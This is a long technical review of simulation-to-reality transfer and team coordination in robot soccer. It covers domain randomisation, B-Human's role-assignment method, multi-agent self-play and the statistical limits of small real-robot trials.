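If the simulator varies conditions widely enough, the real world should be just one more variation. AbstractSim does this on a small scale by drawing a new random error for the ball contact at every push.

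In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) trace the method to a 2017 experiment in which a detector trained only on synthetic images, with random textures, lighting and camera positions, located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. A year later, researchers randomised mass, friction and delay so that a robot could push objects without real-world training. But in another 2018 project, on a four-legged robot, randomisation alone was not enough. The team first had to improve its model of the motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

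Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua took a similar approach to training their robot's kick. They varied the torso's mass and the motors' stiffness by only 5% either way and the ball's mass between 0.40 and 0.45 kg, all of which engineers can measure. Because contact with the ground is hard to measure and differs between surfaces, they varied the friction and bounciness of the feet from 0 to 1. They also delayed commands by up to 20 milliseconds. The kick transferred well to the real robot, though the simulated camera errors and the human motion data also contributed.

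Wide ranges can make a policy too cautious, because it has to cope with every variation. If friction might be very low, the safe choice is to walk slowly everywhere. *FADA* (2026) notes that randomisation is now standard for humanoids but often makes their policies overly conservative. A policy with memory can avoid some of this by working out the current conditions from its recent movements. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot that adapted this way within a fraction of a second.

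### Measuring before randomising

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared measurement with randomisation on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator with a hidden mass and length stood in for the real world. Without any measurements, the policy's return was −771, where values closer to zero are better. After ten measurement runs, training with the estimated mass and length raised it to −344, close to the best result in the study. Varying those estimates by up to 50% then made the policy significantly worse. Randomising over a range wide enough to include the true values, without measuring anything, gave only −749.

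This case favours measurement because only two numbers were unknown and the training simulator used exactly the right equations. Real robots also have errors that no simulator setting can reproduce, such as play in the gears, and Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be more useful for such errors. Labiosa and Hanna's changes fit this division. They matched walking speed, which is easy to measure, and randomised ball contact, which AbstractSim cannot model.

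A field study with a boat that collects floating waste supports these priorities. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) reports that modelling the boat's propulsion better improved robustness more than refining the observation noise did. It recommends adding detail where the policy is most sensitive and randomising the rest mildly, but notes that the order of priorities may differ for other tasks.

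For robots that work directly from images, realistic rendering can matter more than realistic physics. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that more realistic rendering consistently raised real-world success on five robot-arm tasks, while more realistic physics helped less. WisTex United's policies never receive an image, so their simulator doesn't need to render any.

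### Combining simulators with each other and with real data

A team can train with more than one level of simulator detail. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that an accurate simulator can hinder learning, especially for large humanoids. Early in training, a robot explores by making random movements. If every dimension of a robot grows by a factor c, the joint stiffness it needs grows by about c⁴, but the torque its motors can produce grows only by c³. A large robot's random movements therefore reach the torque limits sooner, and it learns less from them.

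The researchers first trained Apollo, a humanoid from Apptronik, in a simplified simulator without joint friction, delays or torque limits. A second network learned to predict how the body would move next. A new policy then learned to reproduce those movements in an accurate simulator with realistic motors, and it worked on the real robot without further training. The paper does not compare this method with training in the accurate simulator from the start, so it does not show that the method is better.

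Deng and colleagues instead correct an abstract simulator with real data. They record a robot's movements, put the simulator into each recorded state, give it the same command and compare its prediction with what really happened. A network learns to correct the difference. Because abstraction hides part of the state, the network has a memory of earlier states and commands. It also learns to predict rewards, so that its memory keeps the information that matters for the task.

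They tested the method on a NAO that had 30 seconds to kick a ball into a goal, with 60 attempts per method:

| Training method | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Abstract simulator, unchanged | 7% |
| Random errors in the commands | 12% |
| Broader randomisation, including friction and ball contact | 40% |
| Correction trained only to predict the next state | 37% |
| Deng and colleagues' full correction | 56% |

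The full correction's success rate also varied less between training runs, by about 5 percentage points compared with 25 for broad randomisation. The correction needed 200 recordings from the real robot. Fine-tuning the original policy on real data achieved only 8% success, so the data were far more useful for improving the simulator than for fine-tuning the policy. In a maze, the correction raised the NAO's success rate from 27% to 73%, and the robot learned to take corners more widely.

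The 7% for the unchanged simulator is a reason for caution about Labiosa and Hanna's 83%. The tasks differed, but both groups used NAOs and very simple simulators, and Labiosa and Hanna also had to adjust their simulator before their robots could learn in it. A simulator that leaves out legs can still work, but only after someone adjusts it for the robot, by hand or with recorded data.

Correction cannot fully make up for detail missing from the training simulator. Deng and colleagues trained policies for a simulated humanoid in a simulator that left out the arms and torso movement. Uncorrected policies failed within 63 time steps in the full simulation, and the corrected one lasted longer. Putting the whole body back into the training simulator stabilised every method. Deng and colleagues have no way to predict how much detail a simulator can lose before correction stops working, so a team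 has to find that limit by testing.

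## Coordinating with teammates and facing opponents

Labiosa and Hanna tested their pairs of robots against a defender that stood still. In a match, every other robot moves, and each acts on its own state estimate, so two teammates may disagree about where the ball is or which of them is closer to it. Opponents try to disrupt the team's plans, and their programmers can change tactics after watching a match. Training is also harder when several robots learn at once, because the best action for one robot depends on what the others do and keeps changing as they improve.

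Champion teams have relied mainly on programmed coordination. B-Human's version has to work with one to eleven robots, because team sizes varied in 2026 and robots sometimes leave the field for time penalties.

### Agreeing on a tactic

B-Human's robots start a match with a fixed strategy, which lists the available tactics and the conditions for switching between them. Each tactic is a set of positions on the field. Tactic 112, for example, has one defender, one midfielder and two forwards besides the goalkeeper. The team changes tactics when the ball has been ahead of or behind a boundary for long enough, or when the number of available field players changes.

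Near such a boundary, robots with slightly different ball estimates can choose different tactics. As Hasselbring and colleagues explain, each robot therefore includes a vote in its messages, and the team adopts the majority's choice. If robots 1, 2 and 5 vote for a defensive tactic and robots 3 and 4 for an attacking one, all five defend. In a tie, the lower-numbered player's choice wins. One robot with a bad ball estimate cannot change the tactic unless the others are almost evenly split. For kick-offs and penalty kicks, the robots skip the vote and use only facts they all have, such as the score.

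Each robot then works out the positions of the entire team. The results agree only if all the robots use the same numbers, so each robot uses its own last communicated position instead of its newer estimate. B-Human's *Data Minimization Challenge* describes how robots in the older league also compressed and decompressed their own data before using it, so that every robot had the same rounding errors. A lost message can still leave one robot with different numbers.

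That compression kept a normal message to 34 bytes, well below the 128-byte limit, and the team typically sent 1,170 of its 1,200 permitted messages in a full game. With ten times as many messages available in 2026, B-Human switched to sending them at regular intervals. However, a team of eleven can send only about one message per robot every 1.1 seconds, and in that time a robot walking at 2 metres per second covers 2.2 metres. B-Human's robots therefore track teammates with their own cameras as well and combine these observations with the messages. The team kept this decentralised design partly because communication often fails at competitions and the message limit may become stricter again.

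Robots can also negotiate roles directly, but then they have to wait for replies. Pavlichenko, Farazi and Ficht (2022) report that the NimbRo team's adult-size robots exchanged roles through requests and responses, which could cause long delays. B-Human's robots don't need replies because each one can calculate the role assignment from messages it has already received.

### Assigning three robots by hand

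B-Human assigns robots to positions so that the longest walk is as short as possible. If several assignments tie, it compares their second-longest walks, then their third-longest, and so on.

In an invented example, robot 1 is the goalkeeper, robot 3 is already at the defender's position and robot 4 at the midfielder's. Robot 2 is returning from a time penalty, and nobody is at the forward's position. The distances are:

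| | Defender | Midfielder | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 2 | 2.5 m | 4.9 m | 6.0 m |
| Robot 3 | 0 m | 3.0 m | 4.9 m |
| Robot 4 | 3.0 m | 0 m | 2.5 m |

Three robots can fill three positions in six ways. The last column is explained below.

| Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 4 | Walks, longest first | Total | Recoded total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | Midfielder | Forward | 3.0, 2.5, 2.5 m | 8.0 m | 24 |
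| Defender | Forward | Midfielder | 4.9, 2.5, 0 m | 7.4 m | 69 |
| Midfielder | Defender | Forward | 4.9, 2.5, 0 m | 7.4 m | 69 |
| Midfielder | Forward | Defender | 4.9, 4.9, 3.0 m | 12.8 m | 144 |
| Forward | Defender | Midfielder | 6.0, 0, 0 m | 6.0 m | 258 |
| Forward | Midfielder | Defender | 6.0, 3.0, 3.0 m | 12.0 m | 288 |

B-Human's rule moves each robot up one position, whereas a rule that minimised the total distance would send robot 2 to the forward's position and leave the other two where they are. At 1 metre per second, B-Human's rule completes the formation in 3 seconds instead of 6, but two robots have to leave positions they had already reached, and the defender's position is briefly empty.

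B-Human took the method from *SCRAM* (MacAlpine, Price and Stone, 2015), which developed it for simulated soccer robots. *SCRAM* shows that the method has two further advantages if the robots are points that walk straight to fixed targets at the same constant speed. First, the robots never collide. If two were going to meet, exchanging their targets would replace both walks with shorter ones, so the method would already have assigned the targets that way. Second, the assignment stays the same while the robots walk, because each robot approaches its own target at full speed and cannot approach any other target faster.

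Real humanoids have width, fall over and walk round obstacles, so neither guarantee holds exactly. B-Human therefore lowers the cost of each robot's current assignment so that robots don't switch assignments over small changes in distance.

### Making the calculation fast enough for eleven

B-Human's original program checked every possible assignment, of which there are 720 for six field players and 3,628,800 for ten. Hasselbring and colleagues measured about 150 milliseconds per solution for ten players on a desktop computer, but their software has to process a new image every 17 milliseconds.

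MacAlpine and colleagues recode the distances to avoid checking every assignment. The program sorts all the entries in the distance table, numbers them from zero, and replaces each distance with 2 to the power of its number. Equal distances share the lowest of their numbers. In the example, 0 m becomes 1, 2.5 m becomes 4, 3.0 m becomes 16, 4.9 m becomes 64 and 6.0 m becomes 256. Each new value is larger than the sum of all the smaller entries in the table, so no saving on shorter walks can make up for a longer one. B-Human's rule therefore selects the assignment with the lowest recoded total, as the last column of the table shows.

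The Hungarian method, an algorithm from 1955, can find the lowest total without checking every combination. For ten field players, Hasselbring and colleagues found that it ran in well under a millisecond, about 7,000 times as fast as the old program. MacAlpine and colleagues had earlier measured 0.022 milliseconds for ten robots, compared with 317.5 milliseconds for checking every assignment. The recoded numbers are long, but a table of eleven players and eleven positions needs only 121 binary digits, which fit into one 128-bit value.

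### Choosing who plays the ball

One field player normally leaves its position to play the ball. Each robot estimates how long it and its teammates would need to reach a point behind the ball, facing the opposing goal. It adds time for a robot that has to get up or has recently lost the ball, and for a goalkeeper when the ball is far from the goal. The robot already playing the ball receives a bonus (hysteresis), which stops two robots from repeatedly swapping roles. For a few seconds after a team's own free kick, the software adds a large time penalty to the kicker's estimate because the rules do not allow it to touch the ball twice in a row.

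Unlike position assignment, the decision whether to go to the ball uses each robot's latest ball estimate, so the robots can react quickly but may disagree. In a hypothetical example, two robots are equally far from the ball and compare the distances with independent errors, and each is equally likely to go or stay. Exactly one goes half the time, both go a quarter of the time, and neither goes a quarter of the time.

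Suppose instead that a robot stays back only if its teammate seems closer by more than one standard deviation of the error. Each robot then stays back 16% of the time. The chance that neither goes falls to 2.5%, but the chance that both go rises to 71%.

B-Human risks sending two robots to the ball to avoid sending none. Two robots that chase the same ball can get in each other's way and leave a gap elsewhere, but if nobody goes, the opponents can take the ball unchallenged. When a teammate reports a ball in a different place, a robot ignores that teammate when deciding whether to go to the ball it has detected itself. If one of the two has detected a false ball, the other can still reach the real one.

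In B-Human's 2022 architecture, the robot playing the ball also keeps its place in the formation. Before 2022, the team's software gave that place to another robot, and this drew players towards the ball. *B-Human 2022* (Röfer, Laue and colleagues, 2023) links the new architecture to more cooperative play with fewer messages.

Each robot without the ball stays in its own region, which contains the points closer to its assigned position than to any other. B-Human's *Position Role* describes how a robot rates points inside its region and moves towards better ones. A forward prefers places where it could receive a pass and score, while a midfielder keeps its distance from teammates. When a robot is missing, its neighbours' regions expand to cover the gap. The robot playing the ball passes if the chance of completing the pass multiplied by the receiver's chance of scoring exceeds its own chance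 of scoring. For example, a pass with an 80% chance of being completed and a 30% chance of a goal afterwards has a 24% chance of leading to a goal, so the robot prefers it to a direct shot with a 20% chance.

Hasselbring and colleagues do not compare their coordination method with a simpler one, so B-Human's titles do not show how much the voting or the assignment rule contributed.

### Roles computed without coordination

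Each robot on WisTex United's 2024 team simply compared its distance to the ball with its teammates', and Labiosa and colleagues acknowledge that roles could change rapidly as a result.

A small change in the estimated distances could turn an attacker into a supporter, which also changed the network that controlled it. Labiosa and colleagues describe neither a bonus for the robot currently playing the ball nor an allowance for the time a robot needs to turn round. A robot 1 metre from the ball but on the wrong side of it might therefore take priority over one 1.2 metres away and ready to kick. They do not report how often roles changed or whether these changes lost the team any goals.

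The proposed bidding system would require more communication, but a simple timing rule can also stabilise roles. In the software of HULKs, another RoboCup team, the field player closest to the ball becomes the striker, and a timing rule prevents rapid switching between striker and supporter.

### Training a team of four-legged robots

Learned teamwork appeared in simulation well before it reached physical robots. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever et al., 2021) trained two-player teams whose members played individually at first and later learned to pass and move into space.

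In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) brought learned team play to four-legged Unitree Go1 robots. They studied one-against-one play and, in more detail, two attackers against one defender. They first used PPO to train walking, dribbling and kicking skills. A higher-level policy then learned to combine them. Five times a second, it chooses a skill and one of eight directions, or stops the robot. It receives the relative positions of the ball, goals, teammates and opponents, and has a memory of earlier observations.

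All robots on a team run copies of the same policy. They can still play different roles, because the robot near the ball receives different inputs than the one in front of the goal. Because they share one network, every robot's experience improves the whole team.

The method, multi-agent PPO, uses centralised training with decentralised execution. Robot i chooses its action from its own observation oᵢ, but the critic may use information from all the robots:

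aᵢ ~ π(a | oᵢ) on the robot, V(s) only during training.

Suppose an attacker passes and its teammate scores. During training, a critic with access to every robot's position can estimate how much the pass improved the team's chances, even if the passer could not detect whether its teammate was free. The trained robots do not use the critic, so they do not need a central computer during play.

To keep the opponents fixed while a side learns, Su and colleagues train one side at a time through fictitious self-play, in which the learner faces a pool of earlier opponents:

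1. The attackers begin against a pool of defenders that either move randomly or always walk towards the ball.
2. In each practice game, the simulator picks an opponent from the pool, with equal probability for each.
3. The attackers' score is their share of wins plus half their share of draws. When it reaches a threshold, such as 0.8 in the one-against-one games, the team adds a copy of their policy to the attackers' pool.
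4. The defenders then train against that pool in the same way, and the two sides keep alternating.

The learner maximises (1/K) Σ J(π, μₖ), its average return against K frozen opponents μ₁ to μ_K. This target stays fixed until the sides switch, so ordinary PPO can optimise it. Older opponents stay in the pool so that the learner doesn't forget how to beat them.

Su and colleagues give no explicit reward for passing or other teamwork, but they reward a robot for approaching the ball only if it is the closest member of its team, which encourages the players to divide roles. Although the tactics are learned, the system is a hybrid because hand-written code restricts the policy. The code allows kicks only near the ball, keeps a kick going until the ball has moved away, and blocks walking commands that would cause a collision.

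### Results in simulation and on the field

Su and colleagues tested the value of separate layers by comparing their system with an end-to-end policy. Against a stationary opponent, the layered system won 98.3% of 1,000 simulated games, while the end-to-end policy won 37.5%. The end-to-end policy often lost control of the ball or sent it off the field.

The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the layered system also had skills trained in advance with their own rewards. The comparison therefore supports the whole method, including the extra guidance from its designers. The opponent never moved, so the result does not show whether separate layers help against active defenders.

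The researchers also varied the set of skills and trained each version three times, with different random starting conditions. The version with all three skills learned fastest. Adding dribbling to walking improved ball control, but without a kick, the policy never learned to score in some training runs. The researchers had also trained a skill for receiving passes, but removed it after the higher-level policy stopped choosing it. Turning to stop the ball and then turning back took too long, and dribbling or kicking the moving ball straight away worked better.

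During self-play, the attackers learned to choose between passing the ball and running with it, depending on the defender. In one simulated game, an attacker waited with the ball until the defender approached, then passed to its teammate. In another, one attacker blocked the defender's path while the other moved round them. The defenders learned to intercept passes and counterattack.

The physical tests used three robots on a 10 by 8 metre field, without motion capture. Each robot located itself and a reflective ball with a laser scanner and broadcast its position to the others. Two attackers passed and scored against a hand-written defender that always walked towards the ball. In other games, a learned defender intercepted the ball and counterattacked, and a robot passed to a human teammate who scored. These examples show learned passing works on real robots, but Su and colleagues report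 no win rates for these games, so its reliability is unknown.

Larger teams would need more training and communication, and robots would block one another's view of the ball more often. A competition for simulated robot arms suggests that learned coordination is harder with more participants. Kang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Advances and Innovations in the Multi-Agent Robotic System (MARS) Challenge* that the three best teams averaged 28.3% and 9.3% success on two two-arm tasks, 1% on a three-arm task and 0% on a four-arm task. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the number of arms may not explain the whole drop.

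### Blocking and stealing in a building contest

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, trained teams of small wheeled robots to build with blocks and ramps. In their contest, two teams each try to build a two-floor structure, but there is one block too few for both to finish. When one team reaches a set success rate, the researchers freeze its policy and train the other team until it learns to counter that policy.

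The robots learned to interfere with their opponents as well as to build. One entered the other team's area and raised a block to stop them from finishing, a tactic that also appeared on the physical robots. Another took a block from the opponents' structure and used it to complete its own team's building. Nobody had programmed either tactic. Both follow from the rules of the contest, because a team that prevents its opponent from finishing can still win. Developers who train robots this way therefore have to put every rule they care about into the simulator. A soccer policy trained without penalties for fouls, for instance, could learn to push opponents over.

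Working with several robots also created a timing problem. In the fast training simulator, all robots finish each action at the same moment. Real robots take longer to turn or start moving, so teammates finish their actions at different times and reach situations that never came up in training. Zhao and colleagues recorded such situations in a slower, more realistic simulator, then started new training games from them.

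The change, combined with random action failures during training, raised the share of contests that ended with a completed building from 43% to 67% in the realistic simulator. In a cooperative task where robots arranged blocks into letters, success rose from 47% to 77%. Each percentage comes from 30 simulated attempts. The contest percentages count wins by either team, so they measure how often games reached a result, not how hard either team was to beat.

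### Weaknesses that opponents can use

WisTex United's ball-handling policies and the Tsinghua kick were trained without opponents and do not receive opponents' positions, so they cannot learn to anticipate a tackle. A defender could also exploit WisTex United's half-metre rule without touching the ball, by repeatedly stepping into and out of that range so that the attacker keeps abandoning its kick.

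Self-play trains a policy against moving opponents, but only those in the pool. If the score in Su and colleagues' method covers the whole pool, a policy that always beats eight of ten opponents and always loses to the other two reaches the threshold of 0.8. A policy can also score well by exploiting habits that every opponent in the pool shares. For example, the defenders in the pool all use the same three skills, while a RoboCup opponent may walk faster or kick farther.

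Changing the starting positions can lower performance even against a familiar opponent. Su and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated games in each condition against a defender from the original pool, the one that always walks towards the ball. The final attackers won 89.2% of games from their usual starting positions, 81.9% when the defender started from a wider area, and 68.9% when the attackers did. The researchers describe this as robust, and the attackers still won most games. But the defender's tactics never changed, so the test does not measure how the attackers would do against a new style of play.

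Games between two copies of the same policy cannot replace such a test. In *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026), two copies of a humanoid's tennis policy kept up simulated rallies of up to 25 shots. The policy was not trained through self-play, which the paper leaves to future work. Long rallies show that the robot can return the shots it typically hits, but they don't test it against a determined opponent who looks for shots it cannot return.

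An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to exploit the weaknesses of a finished policy, called the victim. The victim no longer learns, so the attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning to find those weaknesses by playing against it repeatedly. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) cites work by Gleave and colleagues in which such attackers succeeded in zero-sum games, even against victims trained through self-play to be robust.

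In the craft-robot training loop, each team similarly searches for a counter-strategy to a frozen opponent. A high success rate against the current opponent is therefore weak evidence of how a policy will do once somebody trains against it.

Evidence from physical robots comes mainly from a different kind of attack, in which the attacker alters the robot's camera images. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) describes 620 trials in which researchers did this to a surgical robot's policy. The attacks reduced success rates by 61% on average, and some looked like natural changes in lighting. Training on altered images helped only partly and made the policies worse under normal conditions. These results do not show how well one soccer robot could exploit another, because an opponent can only change what is in front of the camera, for example by hiding the ball.

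A hybrid's structure limits some of these attacks. WisTex United's policies receive a few estimated positions instead of images, so an unusual colour or pattern on an opponent can affect them only if it misleads the detector or the state estimator. An opponent can still exploit the policies by moving in ways they handle badly. Opponents can exploit hand-written tactics too, but programmers can change those at half-time. A robot can also be less predictable if it chooses at random between several good options, as DeepMind's table-tennis robot does with its strokes.

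Learning to exploit a policy takes far more practice games than a tournament provides, so a new policy is protected during its first competition. The protection weakens once the team publishes its code, as RoboCup has required, because opponents can then train against it in a simulator for as long as they like before the next tournament.

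## What match results and robot trials show

Hybrid robots won RoboCup titles in 2024, 2025 and 2026, usually by wide margins. These results are good evidence that the complete systems work against opponents their builders do not control, but much weaker evidence about the learned parts, because a match tests a whole team at once. Controlled trials can test one part at a time, but many trials on real robots made only about ten attempts per version.

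### The match record

The table includes ARTEMIS for comparison, since it won without any reinforcement learning.

| Team | Competition | Result | Learned through trial and error | Programmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WisTex United, 2024 | RoboCup, second division of the Standard Platform League | 7 wins in 8 games, 39–7 | Field players' decisions | Walking, kicking, goalkeeper, choice of policy |
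| ARTEMIS, 2024 | RoboCup, adult size | Champion, 45 goals in 6 matches | Nothing | Movement and tactics |
| Tsinghua Hephaestus, 2025 | RoboCup, adult size, and World Humanoid Robot Games | Two titles, 76–11 | Finding, approaching and kicking the ball | Tactics, roles, when to use the learned policy |
| Tsinghua Hephaestus, 2026 | RoboCup, Large Division | Won every match, including the final by 6–2 | Probably a later version of the 2025 kick | Probably tactics and roles, as in 2025 |
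| B-Human, 2026 | Four events, Middle Division | 24 wins in 24 games, 283–12 | Walking, kicking, standing up | Tactics, roles, passing decisions |

The results for 2024 and 2025 come from Labiosa and colleagues, Wang and colleagues at UCLA, and Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua. B-Human's total is the sum of the 24 scores that Hasselbring and colleagues list. The teams had different robots, team sizes and opponents, so the goal totals cannot be used to rank them.

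Hephaestus won its four knockout matches in 2026 by 9–1, 8–0, 5–0 and 6–2, according to *Tsinghua Team Retains RoboCup Humanoid Soccer Title* (Chen, 2026). The final was level at 1–1 at half-time. The team again used the Booster T1 robot, but its software is less clear. Its team description lists coordination and a wider range of soccer skills as ongoing research (Tsinghua Hephaestus, 2026). Its software survey links to Booster's public demonstration code and names no component from another team. The best clue is a report on a tournament in Beijing later that summer, *Tsinghua's Hephaestus Team Defends Its Humanoid Soccer Title* (Zeng, 2026), which describes continued development of the 2025 kicking method, with short passing moves added. The team therefore probably used a version of the learned kick at RoboCup in July as well.

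Reports of failures are much rarer than reports of goals. B-Human had 0.4 penalties per game at RoboCup 2026, the fewest of any team. ARTEMIS's foot attachments broke during its 2024 matches, so the UCLA team reinforced them and fastened them so that people could replace one in about 10 seconds. The team also lists getting the robot to stand up without help as future work. The Tsinghua robot never fell in its kicking trials, but the papers on the 2024 and 2025 champions don't include how often robots fell in matches.

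### Why a title does not isolate the learned part

Code borrowed from B-Human helped WisTex United win its title, but Labiosa and colleagues note that other teams in both divisions also built on that code. It therefore gave WisTex United less of an advantage than if no other team had used it. A comparison with those teams would still need to account for which version each one used and how well each adapted it.

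Hardware became a more important factor in 2026. Booster Robotics (2026) reports that 38 of 59 teams used its robots and that they won the titles in all three size divisions. *China Retains Title at RoboCup 2026* (Liu and Wei, 2026) reports that only five teams had used them the year before. The three titles are limited evidence that Booster's hardware is better. If every team had the same chance of winning and Booster's share of teams was the same in each division, its robots would win all three about 27% of the time. Strong teams may also have been more likely to choose them. Ubbo Visser, president of the RoboCup Federation, credits both the new hardware and AI for the higher level of play (quoted in Jiang, 2026, *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title*).

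Matches between teams with the same robot provide better evidence about software. The losing finalist in the Large Division, CAU Mountain Sea (2026) from China Agricultural University, also developed its software for the T1. At the Beijing tournament that Zeng describes, the large-robot division switched to the new Booster T2. Hephaestus had three weeks to prepare and won the final 10–1. In the Middle Division, B-Human played HTWK Robots from Leipzig six times in 2026 and won by a combined 53–6. HTWK Robots (2026) had also moved to Booster's K1 and T1 and was working on learned walking, dribbling and kicking. Something other than the model of robot must explain most of these margins, but it could be tactics, perception or practice as easily as reinforcement learning.

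A list of champions also leaves out the hybrids that lost. Badger Bots lost 15–0 to B-Human at an event in Beijing. The team had planned to combine learned decisions with a learned walk on the same type of robot. Its defeat is no fairer a test of learned decisions than WisTex United's title, because Badger Bots was also new to the robot and used different vision software. But if the title counts as evidence for learned decisions, the defeat has to count as evidence against them.

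The strength of the opposition varied too. WisTex United won against the league's weaker teams, and Hephaestus won its 2025 RoboCup title in a small field. UT Austin News' *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026* (2026) reports that the division for large humanoids grew from four teams in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Hephaestus's second RoboCup title is therefore more convincing than its first.

Teams also change their software during a tournament, as WisTex United did between its 2–1 and 8–0 wins over the same opponent. Chance could explain some of the difference. If the team's scoring rate had stayed the same and goals came independently, ten goals over two games would split 8–2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time. In 2026, Water, a team from Beijing Information Science and Technology University, lost 4–1 to Hephaestus in the group stage and quickly revised its strategy, according to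 Qianlong.com's *Beijing Universities Sweep the Medals at the Robot World Cup* (2026). It then lost 5–0 to Hephaestus in the semi-final. In both cases, the effect of the team's changes can't be separated from luck, damaged robots or changes by the other team.

Hasselbring and colleagues suggest that B-Human's new walk and kick made its older tactics effective. If so, credit is also hard to divide between skills and tactics, because each is worth more when the other is good. Testing this would take four versions of the team, combining either the old tactics or a simpler set with either the learned skills or the K1's built-in ones. If B-Human's explanation is right, improving only the skills or only the tactics would add much less than improving both.

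### What matches test that laboratory trials miss

The 2026 RoboCup tournament exposed faults in UT Austin Villa's system that laboratory practice had not. UT Austin News reports that the team had practised with two robots on a smaller field. The larger field at RoboCup revealed weaknesses in localisation and made the ball harder to find. The team also had to borrow a third robot with different cameras and firmware, and spent much of the first two days adapting its software.

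Other faults appeared only under match rules or pressure from opponents. The robot taking an indirect free kick repeatedly tried to pass when it had no teammates on the field, a fault that a scoring trial with a fixed number of robots would not reveal. Strikers also spent so long lining up a shot that defenders had time to block it, which a trial with a stationary defender might not reveal. The free-kick fault could have been found without a real match, and the team concluded that more thorough simulation of its game logic would have saved time at the event.

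Matches also test how long a system keeps working. In laboratory trials such as Tsinghua's kicking tests, each attempt starts fresh, but in a match the robot has to play on after a collision, a bad position estimate or a foul, and one problem can lead to another. ARTEMIS's foot attachment had to survive repeated kicks and contact with other robots, which is why the team learned about its weak points in competition.

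The final score is nevertheless a poor summary of a match. A team that wins 10–0 may have made many errors that its opponent was too weak to exploit. Scores between the same two teams also vary a great deal. In the UCLA team's simulated matches, a strategy of kicking the ball away from opponents did better on average than always shooting, but its most common result was a loss, so judging it from one match would probably give the wrong answer.

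### What ten trials can establish

Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce the difference between two small sets of trials. In one of Labiosa and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained in a detailed simulator scored in 9 of 10 attempts on real robots, and one trained in a simple simulator scored in 4. Together they scored 13 goals in 20 attempts. If the two policies were equally good, those 13 goals would be distributed between them at random. The number of ways to give the first policy at least nine goals is

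C(10,9)·C(10,4) + C(10,10)·C(10,3) = 2,100 + 120 = 2,220,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are C(20,13) = 77,520 possible distributions in total, so the probability is 2.9%. A two-sided test also counts equally large differences in favour of the other policy, which doubles the result to 5.7%, or p ≈ 0.06.

The same calculation gives the following values for the experiments on real robots in that paper.

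| Comparison | Successes | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| All four policies, or without the mid-field policy | 6/10 and 0/10 | 0.01 |
| All four policies, or without the near-goal policy | 6/10 and 4/10 | 0.66 |
| All four policies, or without the ball-duel policy | 6/10 and 3/10 | 0.37 |
| Detailed or simple simulator, goalkeeper only | 9/10 and 7/10 | 0.58 |
| Detailed or simple simulator, goalkeeper and defender | 9/10 and 4/10 | 0.06 |
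| Speed commands or destinations, dribbling | 7/10 and 1/10 | 0.02 |

Only the first and last comparisons are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Running six tests also raises the chance of a false positive. The simplest correction divides the threshold by six, to 0.008, and none of the differences is significant at that level. That correction is strict, and other evidence can compensate for a small sample. For example, speed commands also did clearly better in simulation. The policy trained in the detailed simulator did better in both of its tests on real robots, and combining them gives 18 of 20 against 11 of 20 (p ≈ 0.03).

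A high p-value does not show that two versions are equally good. Suppose that removing a policy halves the true success rate, from 60% to 30%. With ten attempts per version, a gap must be at least five successes, and usually six, to be significant at the 0.05 level, so Fisher's test would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take almost 50 attempts per version.

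Confidence intervals make the same uncertainty visible, but the method of calculating them matters. Labiosa and colleagues used bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results. For the version without the mid-field policy, they print 0/10 ± 0. Every new sample drawn from ten failures also contains ten failures, so the interval has zero width, as if the true rate were certainly zero. In fact, a robot that scores 31% of the time would still fail ten times in a row with probability

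(1 − 0.31)¹⁰ ≈ 0.024.

An exact 95% interval therefore runs from 0% to about 31%. The printed 9/10 ± 1.5 is instead too wide, since it extends to 10.5 goals in ten attempts.

Training again with the same method can produce a better or worse policy, as it did in Deng and colleagues' experiments on the NAO. Ten or more attempts with one network show only how well that network performs, so evaluating the method requires several networks, each trained separately.

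### Failures, interventions and results by opponent

For a robot that has to keep working for a whole match, a failure rate is more informative than a success rate in one-minute attempts. A team could count falls, freezes, fouls and departures from the field, then divide each count by the total hours its robots played. It would need many hours of play to show that failures are rare. After T hours without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/T per hour, at 95% confidence. Ten hours without a failure are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3 failures an hour, which means roughly a 10% chance of at least one failure in a 20-minute match.

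A team's hourly penalty rate depends on which playing time is counted. B-Human averaged 0.4 penalties per game at RoboCup 2026, or about three in eight games. If every game lasted 20 minutes, the team had 1.1 penalties an hour. But Hasselbring and colleagues also report 1.24 goals a minute, and at that rate B-Human's 73 goals took only 59 minutes, presumably because the goal rate covers only part of the scheduled time. Three penalties in 59 minutes is about three an hour. A comparison between teams also has to allow for the number of robots on the field, since five robots have more opportunities to foul than three.

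Human interventions are worth counting separately, because a person who catches a falling robot or restarts its software can hide a failure. B-Human built a wireless emergency stop into its router to halt the robots during development and practice matches. If the team recorded each use and the reason for it, it could count how often a person considered the robots unsafe or out of control.

The euROBIN Coopetition, a European robotics contest in Nancy in November 2024, built help and errors into its scoring. Serra, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions*, describe how the organisers divided each task into milestones, such as opening a dishwasher. A completed milestone earned

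l · (b(1 + q/50) − p),

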